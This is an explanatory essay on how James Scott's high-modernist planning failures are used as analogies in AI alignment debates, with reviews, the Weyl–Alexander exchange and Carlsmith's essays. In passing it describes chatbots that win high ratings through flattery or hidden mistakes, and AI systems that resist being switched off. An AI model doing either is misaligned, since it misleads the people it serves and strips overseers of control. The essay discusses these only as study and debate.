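# High-modernist planning failures as analogies in writing about AI alignment

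## The planning failures and the alignment problem they are compared with

High modernism is strong confidence that experts can redesign a society from above on scientific lines. James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, did much to popularize the term. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) studies large state schemes that were meant to improve people's lives but ended up harming them, including planted forests, collective farms, resettled villages and a capital city built from nothing. Scott finds roughly the same pattern in each. Officials choose the few things they can count, rebuild the place around them, and lose something they hadn't counted but turn out to need.

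AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want from them. Researchers in the field have long worried about a similar pattern, in which designers give a capable system a measurable goal, the system pursues it very well, and whatever the goal left out suffers. *High Modernism made our world* (2024), which the political scientist Henry Farrell published the week after Scott died, makes a related comparison. It likens the planners of the 1960s to Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who expected algorithms and objective functions (formulas whose value a program maximizes) to make the world more efficient and more harmonious. Farrell mostly had social media companies in mind, which is a rather different concern from AI systems that slip out of human control. How strongly such a comparison supports an argument depends on what happened in Scott's cases and on what the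 writer wants to prove with them.

### Legibility, local knowledge and high modernism

The small road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut, is Route 77 on state maps, but people in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells locals where the road goes, which is the main thing they want to know, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Scott uses this example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a short summary of the book's ideas, and asks the reader to imagine bleeding to death on the Durham Road while an ambulance dispatcher tries to work out which one.

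Numbering a road makes it legible. Scott calls people and land legible when they are arranged so that a distant authority can count, tax and direct them. Much of ordinary government consists of making them legible through censuses, land registers, standard weights and permanent surnames. When Florence tried to register its subjects in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only a fifth did in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, farther from the tax collector. The Florentines understood what the register was for, and their deliberate delays helped make it fail.

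Legibility is useful, and ambulances rely on it to reach people. But the standard scheme leaves out what the local names carried. Scott calls the larger thing at risk metis, a Greek word he uses for practical skill that people gain by experience in one place and can't easily write down as rules. One example from his book, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2017), is the Russian village of Novoselok. A household there might farm ten to fifteen separate strips, with at least one in each of the village's ecological zones. This spread each family's risk, though it looks like a mess on a map. When families grew or shrank, the villagers could adjust their shares by moving small stakes along one side of a field. They divided irregular fields by yield rather than area. A surveyor would want to know how much land each household owned, but the villagers had no use for that figure.

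High modernism is a belief, while legibility is an arrangement, so tax officials can want legibility without being high modernists. Farrell quotes Scott's short description of high modernism as "a sweeping, rational engineering of all aspects of social life" for the sake of improving the human condition. Scott finds it on the left and the right, in Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier and the New York road builder Robert Moses. All three trusted knowledge that fits into explicit rules and principles, which Scott calls techne, and had little patience with knowledge that doesn't.

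### Four schemes, as Scott tells them

The accounts given here are Scott's. Historians have since corrected parts of them, and Scott admits in a footnote to the 2010 summary that he too simplifies by abbreviating.

Scientific forestry began in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to manage the revenue of the princely states rationally. They wanted to know how much salable timber and firewood a forest could yield each year. As Scott describes in Cato Unbound, foresters marked off sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class with the geometry of cones, and drew up tables of expected growth. They used the tables to plan a harvest that they believed the forest could sustain. The tables left out the fodder, thatch, nuts, medicines, kindling and bedding that villagers took from the same woods. They also left out nearly all the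 plants, insects and animals, apart from the large game that aristocrats hunted.

At first foresters only counted the forest this way. Then they replanted it to match the count, with a single species, Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age and in straight rows. Crews could follow a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century the planted forests gave steady yields at low cost, and foresters in other countries copied the method. Then the stands went into steep decline. The trees had been growing in soil that the old forest had built up, and clearing away the underbrush and deadwood had removed much of the life that replenished it. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and disease. In the book Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters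 eventually paid for fertilizers and pesticides, and tried to reintroduce the birds and insects themselves.

The delay before the decline matters as much as the decline itself. For most of a century, anyone who checked the scheme against its own figures would have judged it a success, and the first generation of foresters retired before the damage appeared.

Soviet collectivization was the deadliest of the four. From the winter of 1929–30, Stalin's government forced peasants off small holdings and into large collective farms. The government wanted grain for the cities and for export, but it had trouble finding out how much each village had and even more trouble taking it. A few large farms with delivery quotas solved that problem. High-modernist enthusiasm, much of it American, also played a part. Scott describes how three American agricultural experts planned a 375,000-acre Soviet wheat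 farm in a Chicago hotel room in 1928, on land they had never seen.

Officials counted grain deliveries, sown area and machinery. The plan did not account for what farmers knew about their own fields, or for whether they would work willingly on someone else's. Peasants slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over. Famine followed, and Scott gives estimates of the dead that range from three or four million to more than twenty million. Yields of many crops then stagnated for decades. The collective farm failed at farming, but in Scott's judgment it served the state tolerably well as a way to take grain and control the countryside. This complicates using the case as a story of planners defeated by their own measure, because the planners partly got what they wanted on the measure that mattered most to them.

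Tanzania's government, under President Julius Nyerere, moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Scott chose this case partly because the intentions were decent. Nyerere wanted to bring scattered rural people within reach of schools, clinics and clean water, and had at first insisted that nobody should be forced to move. By late 1973 the government had made living in a village compulsory. Officials set out houses in rows, often along roads, and reported progress as the number of villages founded and people moved. They gave little thought to why people had lived where they did, which usually had to do with soils, grazing, and the distance from a house to its fields. Many families ended up a long walk from land they could farm, or on unfamiliar land. Food production fell and the country had to import grain. Many people left the villages when they could.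 Scott thinks things went no worse in large part because the state was weaker and less ruthless than the Soviet one, and the peasants were good at evasion.

Brasília, the capital that Brazil inaugurated in 1960 on a thinly settled plateau, is a milder case. Lúcio Costa drew the plan and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings. They put housing, work, recreation and traffic in separate zones, and housed residents in near-identical superblocks with a calculated allowance of schools and green space. They left out the street corners and crowded squares where Brazilians were used to running into each other. The first residents coined a word for how this felt, *brasilite*, or roughly "Brasília-itis". The plan also had no room for the laborers who built the city, so they put up their own settlements. By 1980, Scott reports, three quarters of the population lived in settlements that the planners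 had not anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of its intended 557,000 people.

These cases involve two different errors, pushing a number too far and mistaking visual order for a working system, even if both begin with someone looking from a distance. The foresters were maximizing a quantity. Costa and Niemeyer were not, in any strict sense; they built a city to match their picture of an orderly one. Scott makes a similar complaint about the Tanzanian villages, where officials took straight rows of houses as a sign that the village worked.

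Scott doesn't say that every attempt at legibility ends this way. *Seeing Like a State* names four conditions that have to come together for the worst disasters:

1. The administrative ordering of nature and society, which is to say legibility and the tools that produce it.
2. A high-modernist ideology.
3. An authoritarian state that is able and willing to use force to carry out its designs.
4. A civil society too weak to resist, often because war, revolution or colonial rule has flattened it.

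Legibility makes the planning possible, ideology supplies the desire for it, the authoritarian state has the will to impose it, and the rest of society is too weak to resist. Scott regards legibility alone as unremarkable, because modern welfare states and dictatorships both depend on it.

The forest fits this list a little awkwardly, because the damage to the soil did not depend on people being too frightened to object, though the villagers' loss of fodder and firewood may have. The book contains two stories. In one, a simplified measure ruins a complex system that nobody fully understood. In the other, rulers impose a simplification on people who know better and can't stop them. Scott also extends the argument beyond governments. He writes in Cato Unbound that large capitalist firms standardize and simplify as much as any state, but that their simplifications have to pay. That remark makes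 the comparison with AI companies easier to draw, though it also weakens the link to conditions three and four.

### Proxies and objectives

Modern AI systems get much of their behavior from training, which repeatedly adjusts a system so that it scores better on some objective. Designers have to supply that objective, but what people want is usually vague or hard to check, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity pursued in place of what they really want. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to give helpful answers may train it using people's ratings of its answers as the proxy. Answers that flatter the rater or contain hidden mistakes can still earn high ratings.

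An optimizer is anything that searches through options for the one that scores highest. Its objective is misspecified when the goal it is given omits or misstates part of what its designers want. Omission can be a severe fault. People often leave something out of a formula because they take it for granted, but the formula then gives it a value of zero, and the optimizer will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something that does add to the score.

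Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Scott describes an older example, the French tax on doors and windows, which dates from the 1790s. The state wanted to tax large houses more than small ones. Measuring every house would have meant going inside, but bigger houses have more windows, so the assessor could count those from outside. The count was a good proxy for the size of existing houses. But because each window now cost money, peasants built new houses and altered old ones to have as few openings as possible, and the number of windows came to reflect the tax as well as the size of the house.

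The treasury could recover lost revenue by raising the rate per window, but the harm to people living in dark, airless houses was harder to repair. Scott says the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century. Nobody had intended it, and the tax formula did not measure it.

In the tax example, householders optimized against a measure that somebody else had set, while the forest's planners optimized a measure of their own. A chatbot that learns to please its raters resembles the householder bricking up a window. An AI system that manages a company or a ministry by its numbers looks more like the forester. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, but the remedies differ, because in the first case the people who set the measure are being outwitted, and in the second they, or the machine acting for them, are optimizing it too hard.

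### What a historical analogy can establish

A spruce plantation doesn't look much like a neural network, but that alone doesn't rule out an analogy between them. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines two cases as analogous when their parts are related in the same way, even if the parts themselves look nothing alike. The source case is the one someone argues from, and the target case is the uncertain one they argue about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or something like it.

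Arguing by analogy sometimes works and is sometimes silly, and according to the encyclopedia nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for telling which. The strength of an analogy depends on how each similarity or difference bears on the conclusion, not on how many similarities there are. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there may be simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so the extra resemblance makes the conclusion less likely. People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from historical cases, and each kind requires different things from the history.

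The least demanding use of an analogy is to illustrate an idea. A writer who wants to explain a misspecified objective to a newcomer can tell the story of the forest. The story has to be clear and memorable, but it needn't be typical or even true, since a fable would do. This use still carries some risk, because illustrations influence what researchers look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the patterns a tuning fork would make. Quantum mechanics later explained that light in an entirely different way.

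One real case, even a freak one, is enough to show that competent planners with good data and every reason to care about the result can wreck the thing they depend on. The forest is such a case, provided it declined for the reasons Scott gives. It gives weaker support to claims about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": having some degree of probability, and deserving to be taken seriously and investigated. Darwin said that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and then examined how many facts the idea could explain. A possibility argument from Scott to AI provides about as much support, which is enough to justify investigating further.

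Claiming a shared mechanism, meaning that the same causes are at work in both cases, requires much more support. The historian has to know why the source case went wrong, which is harder than knowing that it did. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the features the two cases share be causally linked, in the source, to the feature being inferred in the target. According to the encyclopedia, this is a little strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. But Franklin also asked for an experiment to test his prediction, and nobody can rerun collectivization. Paul Bartha's later account keeps the core of Hesse's idea in two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between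 the shared features and the outcome, and the target must have no critical disanalogy, a difference that breaks that connection.

Scott's third and fourth conditions, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist it, are the obvious place to look for a difference between the planning failures and AI alignment. If coercion helped cause the failures by silencing people who could have reported problems, then part of the mechanism is missing for an AI product that customers can drop next month. If coercion only determined how far the damage spread, the mechanism may still apply. Scott's example of German scientific forestry supports the second reading and Soviet agriculture supports the first, so a writer who cites his cases together as evidence of a single mechanism overlooks a difference between them.

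Vivid cases are a poor basis for estimating how often something happens. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, including the successful ones. Calculating one requires defining the class of schemes, collecting cases regardless of how they turned out, and counting the successes. Scott did none of this and didn't mean to; the book's subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. A book about four disastrous plans would read the same whether there had been five large plans or five hundred. Even a good failure rate for state planning would apply to AI only if AI systems belonged in the same class, which is most of what the argument is about.

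Analogies are also used to recommend policies, which is often what readers want most from them. Aristotle gives an early example. To persuade the Athenians that fighting Thebes would be an evil, a speaker can point out that the Thebans' war against their neighbors the Phocians was an evil to the Thebans. The argument relies on the general claim that making war on neighbors is an evil, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat this claim as a hidden premise and demand separate support for it. A policy argument from Scott's cases needs a similar premise, such as that planners should leave more to people with local knowledge. It also needs some evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, points out that a state that can't see into the countryside can't protect anyone there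 from the local landlord's thugs. Someone who argues from the ruined forest to tighter human oversight of AI would have to show that closer oversight could have saved the forest, even though foresters were overseeing it the whole time.

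## What reviewers of Seeing Like a State took from it

People who cite the ruined forest in arguments about AI may not have read Scott's book. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, ended his *Book Review* of it in May 2017 by telling readers to read Scott Alexander's review instead. If many of them took that advice, what the reviewers kept and left out matters a good deal for the comparison with AI.

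Two overlapping communities make up much of this readership. Rationalists try to reason better using tools such as probability theory, and they first gathered around a blog by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Both groups worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster), especially from AI.

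### A recipe for failure

Venkatesh Rao's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010) condensed the book into a seven-step recipe. A planner looks at something complex, such as an old city, and fails to understand how it works. The planner blames the city's irrationality, imagines a blank-slate version of what the city ought to be, and takes the simplicity of that vision as proof that it is rational. Then the planner uses authoritarian power to impose the vision, demolishing the old city if necessary, and watches the vision fail.

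Rao considers the step about blame the big mistake. Scott's four conditions describe a society, while Rao mostly describes an error in a person's thinking. Rao reduces state force to a single step and leaves out the weak civil society. This lets Rao apply the pattern to companies and even to people's private lives, and call it neutral between ideologies. Rao suspects that anxiety causes the error. In a story from the science writer Steven Johnson, a brain researcher explains that people's brains become extremely active trying to find order in white noise, so scans usually start with something like a checkerboard. Rao conjectures that high modernism is the same discomfort with apparent chaos on the scale of a country.

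Rao's psychological explanation fits Brasília better than it fits the spruce plantations. It also applies more easily to the people who design AI systems than to the systems themselves, since a program can maximize timber without preferring straight rows.

Rao's recipe also doesn't account well for the schemes that succeeded. Rao admits that time zones and the metric system came out of much the same recipe. Local time had served local purposes very well, but railroads couldn't run on it. Rao replies that the recipe is still dangerous, because the reformers never weigh the local losses against the wider gains and simply assume that their plan is best for everybody. That may be so, but then the seventh step, "Watch it fail," doesn't follow from the other six. It is an outcome, so someone halfway through a scheme can't use the recipe to tell whether the scheme will fail, as Brasília did, or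 succeed, as standard time did.

Rao was still partway through reading Gibbon when he suggested that the Roman Empire might have fallen this way. Gwern, a pseudonymous reader who later became well known for essays on AI, was more careful, and in a 2011 comment sorted the Byzantine Empire into legible and illegible parts. The tax system was highly legible because officials set a total and divided it among regions, cities and villages. The illegible part was diplomacy, in which the Byzantines relied on secret deals and dropped alliances once they were no longer useful.

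Alexander's *Book Review*, published seven years after Rao's essay, turns the pattern into a running joke. Modern planners put the forest, the city, the farm and the village on an evenly spaced rectangular grid, it goes badly, and the planners get promoted. Alexander then asks why governments kept doing it. In this telling, the high modernists mostly mistook their aesthetic taste for science. States went along because a grid is easier to tax and police, and they could hide that motive behind talk of progress. The schemes worked rather well as instruments of control, even though they failed the people they were supposed to help.

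Alexander's account is darker than Rao's, in which the reformers sincerely want to improve people's lives. Rao's planners most closely resemble a well-meaning AI developer who has misunderstood what people need, while Alexander's resemble a government or company that wants control and gets it. An AI system that helped with this could be doing exactly what its owners asked, and making it follow their wishes more faithfully would make things worse.

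Alexander's summary also obscures how long the forest took to decline. He writes that the spruces grew stunted "after a generation", which a reader could easily take to mean thirty years rather than most of a century.

### What is left after the concessions

Near the end of the review, Alexander lists what Scott concedes. Life expectancy in the old cities was in the forties, because people lived packed together without sewers and died of cholera. Scientific farming raised yields enormously. It's convenient to have a unit of measurement that the local lord can't change, and even modern timber plantations seem to do pretty well. After listing these concessions, Alexander finds it hard to see "what's left of" Scott's case.

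Scott would reply by pointing to his four conditions, which Alexander treats as disastrous only in combination. Alexander guesses that argument between a government and a functioning civil society may let new methods in gradually, so that people can see how each one works, whereas Tanzania got the whole package at once. But he isn't satisfied with this either, because it seems to leave only lessons that nobody needed a book for, such as that authoritarianism is bad.

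Alexander also suspects a sleight of hand in Scott's use of "metis" for both a skill that a person has and an arrangement that nobody planned. Farmers know how to farm, even if they can't explain it, but the residents of an old city don't know how to design one. The city grew out of many separate decisions. To extend his argument from the farmer to the city, Scott has to assume that people pursuing their own ends will produce something good overall. Alexander fears that they will often wreck everything instead.

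Alexander's review mentions the Meiji Restoration in one sentence, as a case where a government changed everything at once and succeeded wildly. Within about ten years of taking power in 1868, Japan's new rulers abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, ended most of the samurai's privileges, and replaced the old rice levies with a money tax on surveyed land. These reforms made the country far more legible to the state, and they were sudden, so they count against Alexander's guess that gradual change makes the difference between success and failure.

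Meiji Japan counts less clearly against Scott's own list. Farmers' riots over the new land tax forced the government to cut the rate from 3 percent of land value to 2.5 in 1877, so Japanese society wasn't prostrate. The reformers were also borrowing institutions that already worked in Europe and America, rather than trying out an untested theory. Meiji Japan refutes the blanket rule against changing everything at once, but not the claim that reformers do better when the people they govern can resist.

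Alexander's most useful doubt is about when to apply the lesson. As a psychiatrist, he has seen doctors refuse to keep prescribing vital drugs until a patient quits marijuana. The patients then got much worse because the marijuana had been keeping them stable, as they had explained many times. He accepts that patients know things their doctors don't, but says he believed this before he read Scott. Without that experience, he would have had no way to choose between the stories of the wise Tanzanian farmer and the parent who refuses vaccines. Someone who cites Scott against an AI lab has the same difficulty, because Scott's cases illustrate a failure without giving a test for it.

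McCluskey thinks Scott is fair about legibility, which made some peasants' taxes more predictable and helped governments track disease, but also helped the Nazis find Jews. He finds Scott repetitive and one-sided on high modernism, and didn't want 250 pages of evidence that Soviet-style planning was destructive. He also thinks Scott sides with Friedrich Hayek in the socialist calculation debate of the early twentieth century, but words his argument so that it doesn't sound like a dispute about socialism. Economists in that debate disagreed about whether planners could run an economy without market prices, and Hayek held that the necessary knowledge was scattered among too many people for any planner to collect. If McCluskey is right, Scott's case depends partly on how much information a planner can gather and process, which can change with technology.

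McCluskey compares Scott's account of Tanzania with that of the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Both regard forcing people into villages as a disaster, but Fukuyama gives it only one paragraph. He leaves the impression that the government's efforts at legibility did more good than harm, mainly because a common language helped people cooperate. McCluskey considers neither account balanced. Writers can present the same government as a warning or a success by choosing which of its policies to discuss.

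Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks Scott blames the wrong condition. The Roots of Progress' *Two mini-reviews* compares Scott's four conditions to the causes of the worst wildfires, which are too much brush, a long dry season, strong winds and a committed arsonist. Crawford argues that authoritarianism, like the arsonist, is different from the other conditions, and that the book should have been a critique of authoritarianism first. He also accuses Scott of treating all order as false and of ignoring the Green Revolution, in which the agronomist Norman Borlaug's new crop varieties greatly increased harvests in poor countries. The first charge goes too far, because Scott readily grants that legibility can be useful. The second conflicts with Alexander's review, which lists the Green Revolution among the things that Scott admits.

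The arsonist analogy fits Soviet collectivization much better than the German forest, where the soil would have failed without any coercion. Applied to AI, Crawford's objection makes Scott's cases less relevant to ordinary products, such as a chatbot that customers can drop, and more relevant to a welfare office that decides claims by algorithm, which has a good deal of power over the claimants. It also makes them more relevant to the scenarios that alignment researchers fear most, in which an AI system resists being switched off and becomes an authority that nobody can refuse. But the objection gives no reason to think those scenarios likely, because the comparison applies only once the AI has that kind of power.

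### Whether existential risk is an exception

Scott often uses "rationalism" as a name for the excesses of high modernism, and Alexander deliberately kept the word. He ends his review by arguing that the rationalist movement shares more than a name with what Scott describes, because rationalists also hope that general skills, raw intelligence and science will let them do well in fields they didn't grow up in. Alexander doubts this will work where people have spent centuries building up metis, so he is wary of rationalist self-help.

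He is more hopeful about existential risk. He writes that no Tanzanian peasants have spent the last few centuries developing traditional research on the subject, so the newcomers aren't arrogantly replacing anybody. A linkpost of the *Book Review* on the Effective Altruism Forum reprints only the opening and closing sections, so its readers get the grids and this reassurance but miss most of the text in between.

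The argument assumes that Scott's warning is about newcomers who push aside people with practical knowledge, and that nobody has practical knowledge of existential risk. The second assumption is roughly true of extinction itself, which nobody can learn about by experience. But the conclusion is less comforting than Alexander suggests, because a researcher who can't be accused of arrogance for ignoring such people also lacks the most likely source of correction. The Tanzanian farmer could have told the planner what was wrong with the plan, whether or not the planner listened.

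The first assumption covers only part of the book. Probably no villager or forester in Saxony knew that the planted forest would exhaust its soil a century later, so that kind of failure can happen even where there are no local experts. If anything, acting on a simplified model of something poorly understood is a fairly good description of existential risk research.

Studying a risk is also different from acting on it, because a paper that estimates the odds of an engineered pandemic displaces nobody. A licensing system for AI, or a program that takes over hospital triage in the name of safety, affects regulators, engineers and nurses who have been doing related work for years. AI was closer to Alexander's picture in 2017 than it is now, because people who train, test and attack large models have since gained a lot of working knowledge, some of it hard to write down. A theorist who ignored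 them would be in much the same position as the agronomist arriving in Tanzania.

Alexander later produced some evidence for his optimism. In August 2019 the economist Glen Weyl criticized effective altruists for focusing on "extremely unlikely" catastrophes, including biological ones. Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that Toby Ord, a philosopher in the movement, was then writing about how diseases from bats could cause catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, had spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness between 2014 and 2019. This is a success for outsiders with rough numbers. But pandemics are a poor test of the claim about missing peasants, because epidemiologists and public health officers have dealt with outbreaks for generations. The episode suggests that newcomers can contribute to a field that already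 has its metis, which is a stronger claim than Alexander made in 2017 and somewhat beside his point.

### The argument over technocracy

*Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl 2019), the essay Alexander was answering, is the clearest attempt to use Scott against AI alignment by name. Weyl defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy and optimize social outcomes, and he calls *Seeing Like a State* perhaps the definitive treatment of its dangers. He says technocrats start from an abstract goal, derive metrics that are easier to measure, and then maximize those. In his account, the public judges the final result and otherwise takes part only through formal channels such as votes, bets and likes, and nobody discovers what the formal system leaves out until the damage is done.

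Weyl's account of the Soviet famine shows how this might work. Stalin and his planners had convinced themselves that Ukrainian nationalists were distorting the reports about food and seed stocks. They treated people who brought warnings as tools of the enemy and often punished them, so fewer warnings came. Weyl says most accounts don't suggest that Stalin intended the deaths, though historians disagree about this. Still, in Weyl's account, coercion both allowed a bad plan to spread and kept the planners from learning that it was failing. He connects these two problems, which are separate in Crawford's wildfire.

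In one of Weyl's more recent examples, businesses and governments use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that score well, to raise numbers such as engagement with advertisements. The experiments are usually short, so they need metrics that change quickly, and these tend to be far removed from the outcomes that matter. Weyl's worst case is Facebook, which he says incited a genocide in Myanmar by maximizing engagement. This example explicitly links Scott to a machine optimizing a proxy, although the machine belongs to an advertising business and is doing what the business wants.

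Weyl's arguments about alignment concern both knowledge and power. He says AI systems are formal systems that a narrow social class builds according to its own idea of the good and its own ability to specify it. If some information essential to the good can never be expressed in that class's formal language, the class can't solve the alignment problem as it has posed it.

This is an argument against trying to write down human values in full and hand them to a powerful optimizer. It is a weaker argument against plans that allow for an incomplete list. Corrigibility researchers, for example, expect to have left something out, so they try to design AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Weyl admits that similar concerns obviously shape how the whole field is framed. He thinks researchers in the field have missed the main implication, which is that people outside it have the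 missing knowledge.

Weyl compares alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem". Asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public assumes that there will be a dictator, which most supporters of democracy would rather avoid. Weyl wants institutions that prevent any small group of people or AI systems from holding hugely disproportionate power. He also wants AI systems whose goals and failure modes are clear to the people who deal with them. An alignment researcher might well agree about the dictator but reply that companies are building powerful systems anyway, so somebody should work on what those systems will do. They would then disagree about whether institutions can prevent such concentrations of power in time, which Scott's cases can't settle.

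In his reply, Alexander mostly questions whether the historical failures are typical. He complains that critics of planning always discuss Soviet farms, Brasília and Robert Moses, and he describes five other cases in the same hostile terms: compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the interstate highways, climate change and the coronavirus lockdowns. Desegregation, for instance, becomes nine unelected lawyers with Latin phrases overturning the school systems of thousands of small communities. If critics' descriptions of Brasília also fit decisions that went well, Scott's examples may be famous because they are unusual. Five hand-picked successes don't establish a success rate either, but they show that a scheme can fit the description and still be a good idea.

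Alexander's examples work better against Weyl than against Scott. Tens of thousands of people attended rallies against smallpox vaccination in nineteenth-century England. Americans started hundreds of freeway revolts, and where the government couldn't crush them, it moved the roads to places with less political influence. Scott's fourth condition, a society unable to resist, was therefore missing, and the roads ended up roughly where he might have predicted. Climate change is an odd example because Alexander's complaint is that the United States didn't do what the experts proposed.

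Alexander also points out that Weyl's examples don't fit his own definition. Robert Moses had no formal training in planning, and Oscar Niemeyer designed Brasília without first testing whether a modernist village did better than an ordinary one. Alexander thinks the word "technocracy" combines several separate questions: whether planning is top-down or bottom-up, whether decisions follow fixed rules or human judgment, how democratic the government is, how far expert opinion outweighs popular opinion, and whether anyone consults the people affected. He adds that Weyl uses "legibility" for plans the public can understand, which is the reverse of Scott's meaning.

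The choice between rules and judgment interests Alexander most, and it bears directly on AI. Formal rules restrict the people who apply them, and outsiders can inspect rules for bias in a way they can't inspect intuition. He cites research in which an algorithm for diagnosing psychosis did better than doctors, and usually better than doctors who had its answer and could overrule it. If that result generalizes, human oversight can make a good system worse, and the advice people usually draw from Scott would sometimes be harmful. But researchers could check the diagnoses, whereas in Scott's forestry example the result that mattered took a century to appear.

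Alexander does not respond to Weyl's section on AI, saying it is so much worse than the rest that it would be kinder to everyone to skip it. In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl links to an article and promises a paper, but otherwise doesn't return to the subject. So the best-known debate about Scott among these readers hardly addresses whether his cases bear on alignment.

The rest of Weyl's rejoinder is more conciliatory than the essay. He concedes that he knew too little about the rationalists' views. He designs economic mechanisms himself and says he meant the piece partly as self-criticism. But he objects to two of the successes Alexander cites. He says decades of community activism came before school desegregation, so calling it a technocratic invention leaves out most of its history. This is a fair point, since the Supreme Court was ruling on lawsuits by Black families who knew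 the schools well. On the coronavirus, he says Taiwan did best, and that Audrey Tang, one of the leaders of its response, had spent time among Silicon Valley's rationalists and come away repelled.

Other bloggers were less hostile to Weyl than Alexander was. *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls Weyl's critique pretty good for an outsider's. *On Scott contra Weyl* finds his main thesis sensible and cites surgeons who refused to wash their hands as an example of experts who simply do what they want. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* applies the label to Weyl himself, arguing that the coronavirus roadmap he helped write at Harvard was a lot worse than Tang's response.

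### Scott in writing about alignment

Even in 2025 and 2026, few essays about AI alignment explicitly drew on Scott. Recent work on AI does cite him, but usually about something else. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) uses his account of legibility to describe life in a world that software has reduced to abstractions. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) almost reverses the usual lesson. It starts from the idea that institutions see only what fits their standard metrics. A music streaming service, for instance, records only certain aspects of how people listen. The paper then proposes using language models to make cultural meaning visible to such institutions, and explicitly sets aside the question of meaning inside the models.

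*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) casts whoever governs AI as the planner, and uses Scott's account of metis to argue that many centers of decision can succeed where a single one can't. *Seeing Like a System* (2026), a working paper, is closer to the subject of alignment. It compares the pressure to simplify that comes with deploying AI to earlier high-modernist planning, and attributes AI failure more to the legibility that large-scale coordination requires than to technical faults. If this is right, a better-trained model might not help much, because the organization around it would still need everything in a form the organization could process. This diagnosis differs from that of a misspecified objective, which a designer could at least hope to correct. Of all these writers, only Weyl compares the AI itself to a ruler, and his example is a dictator rather than one of Scott's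 foresters.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, makes a point close to Scott's without naming him. The essay belongs to a series about otherness and control in the age of AI, and "yang" is Carlsmith's word for the urge to act on the world and control it. He mentions people who set out to plan an economy, design the perfect city or alter an ecosystem "just so", and who learn to hold back next time. He says rationalists have seen these failures, at least in some blog posts, and his footnotes point to Alexander.

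Carlsmith is interested in a tension in Alexander's thinking. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* describes competition that forces everyone to give up what they value to keep competing. He raised the same fear against Scott's faith in unplanned order. Alexander grants that perfect coordination from above risks a Stalin, but he ends by wanting a "Gardener" over the entire universe who would optimize for human values. Readers like Alexander can find the planner in Scott's book alarming and still hope for a better one. Carlsmith has heard the suggestion that the communists "just needed better AIs". He notes that the usual reasons for caution are ignorance and weakness, and that people who expect superintelligent AI expect it to remove both.

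In *On green*, Carlsmith looks for an objection to high-modernist planning that would hold even if the planner knew everything. "Green" is his name for respect toward nature, tradition and what already exists, and his main guide to it is the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. He thinks alignment researchers want something green from AI when they look for systems that are corrigible or have little impact, and he compares a misaligned AI to an invasive species. He also thinks green often means settling for too little in the future, and he suspects that green opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops was mistaken.

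Carlsmith's example is an ancient redwood that somebody casually cuts down for lumber. He feels that this would be wrong but admits that he can't clearly explain why. Scott's foresters went wrong because they didn't understand what they were cutting down, whereas the person who cuts down the redwood might understand it completely.

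## How accurate and how typical the historical cases are

Alexander, Weyl and the others argued about what Scott's cases mean, and mostly assumed that they happened as he tells them. Specialists in forestry, Soviet history and East Africa have been less willing to assume this. Scott's book is also about schemes that failed, so it doesn't show how often such schemes fail.

### How badly the planted forests did

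The forest story tends to get grimmer as people repeat it. Scott labels it "A Parable" in his table of contents, and in his version the damage takes most of a century to appear. *How central planning ruined forests* (2025) excerpts a book review in which the forests start to wither "a few decades on". *Monocultured forests die*, a page of reading notes, quotes a version in which the forests ended up "all but dead" and someone coined the word *Waldsterben*, or "forest death", for the result. Scott uses the word too, but only for the worst cases. The word became common in the early 1980s, when Germans feared that air pollution was killing their forests, which is a different problem from planting too much spruce.

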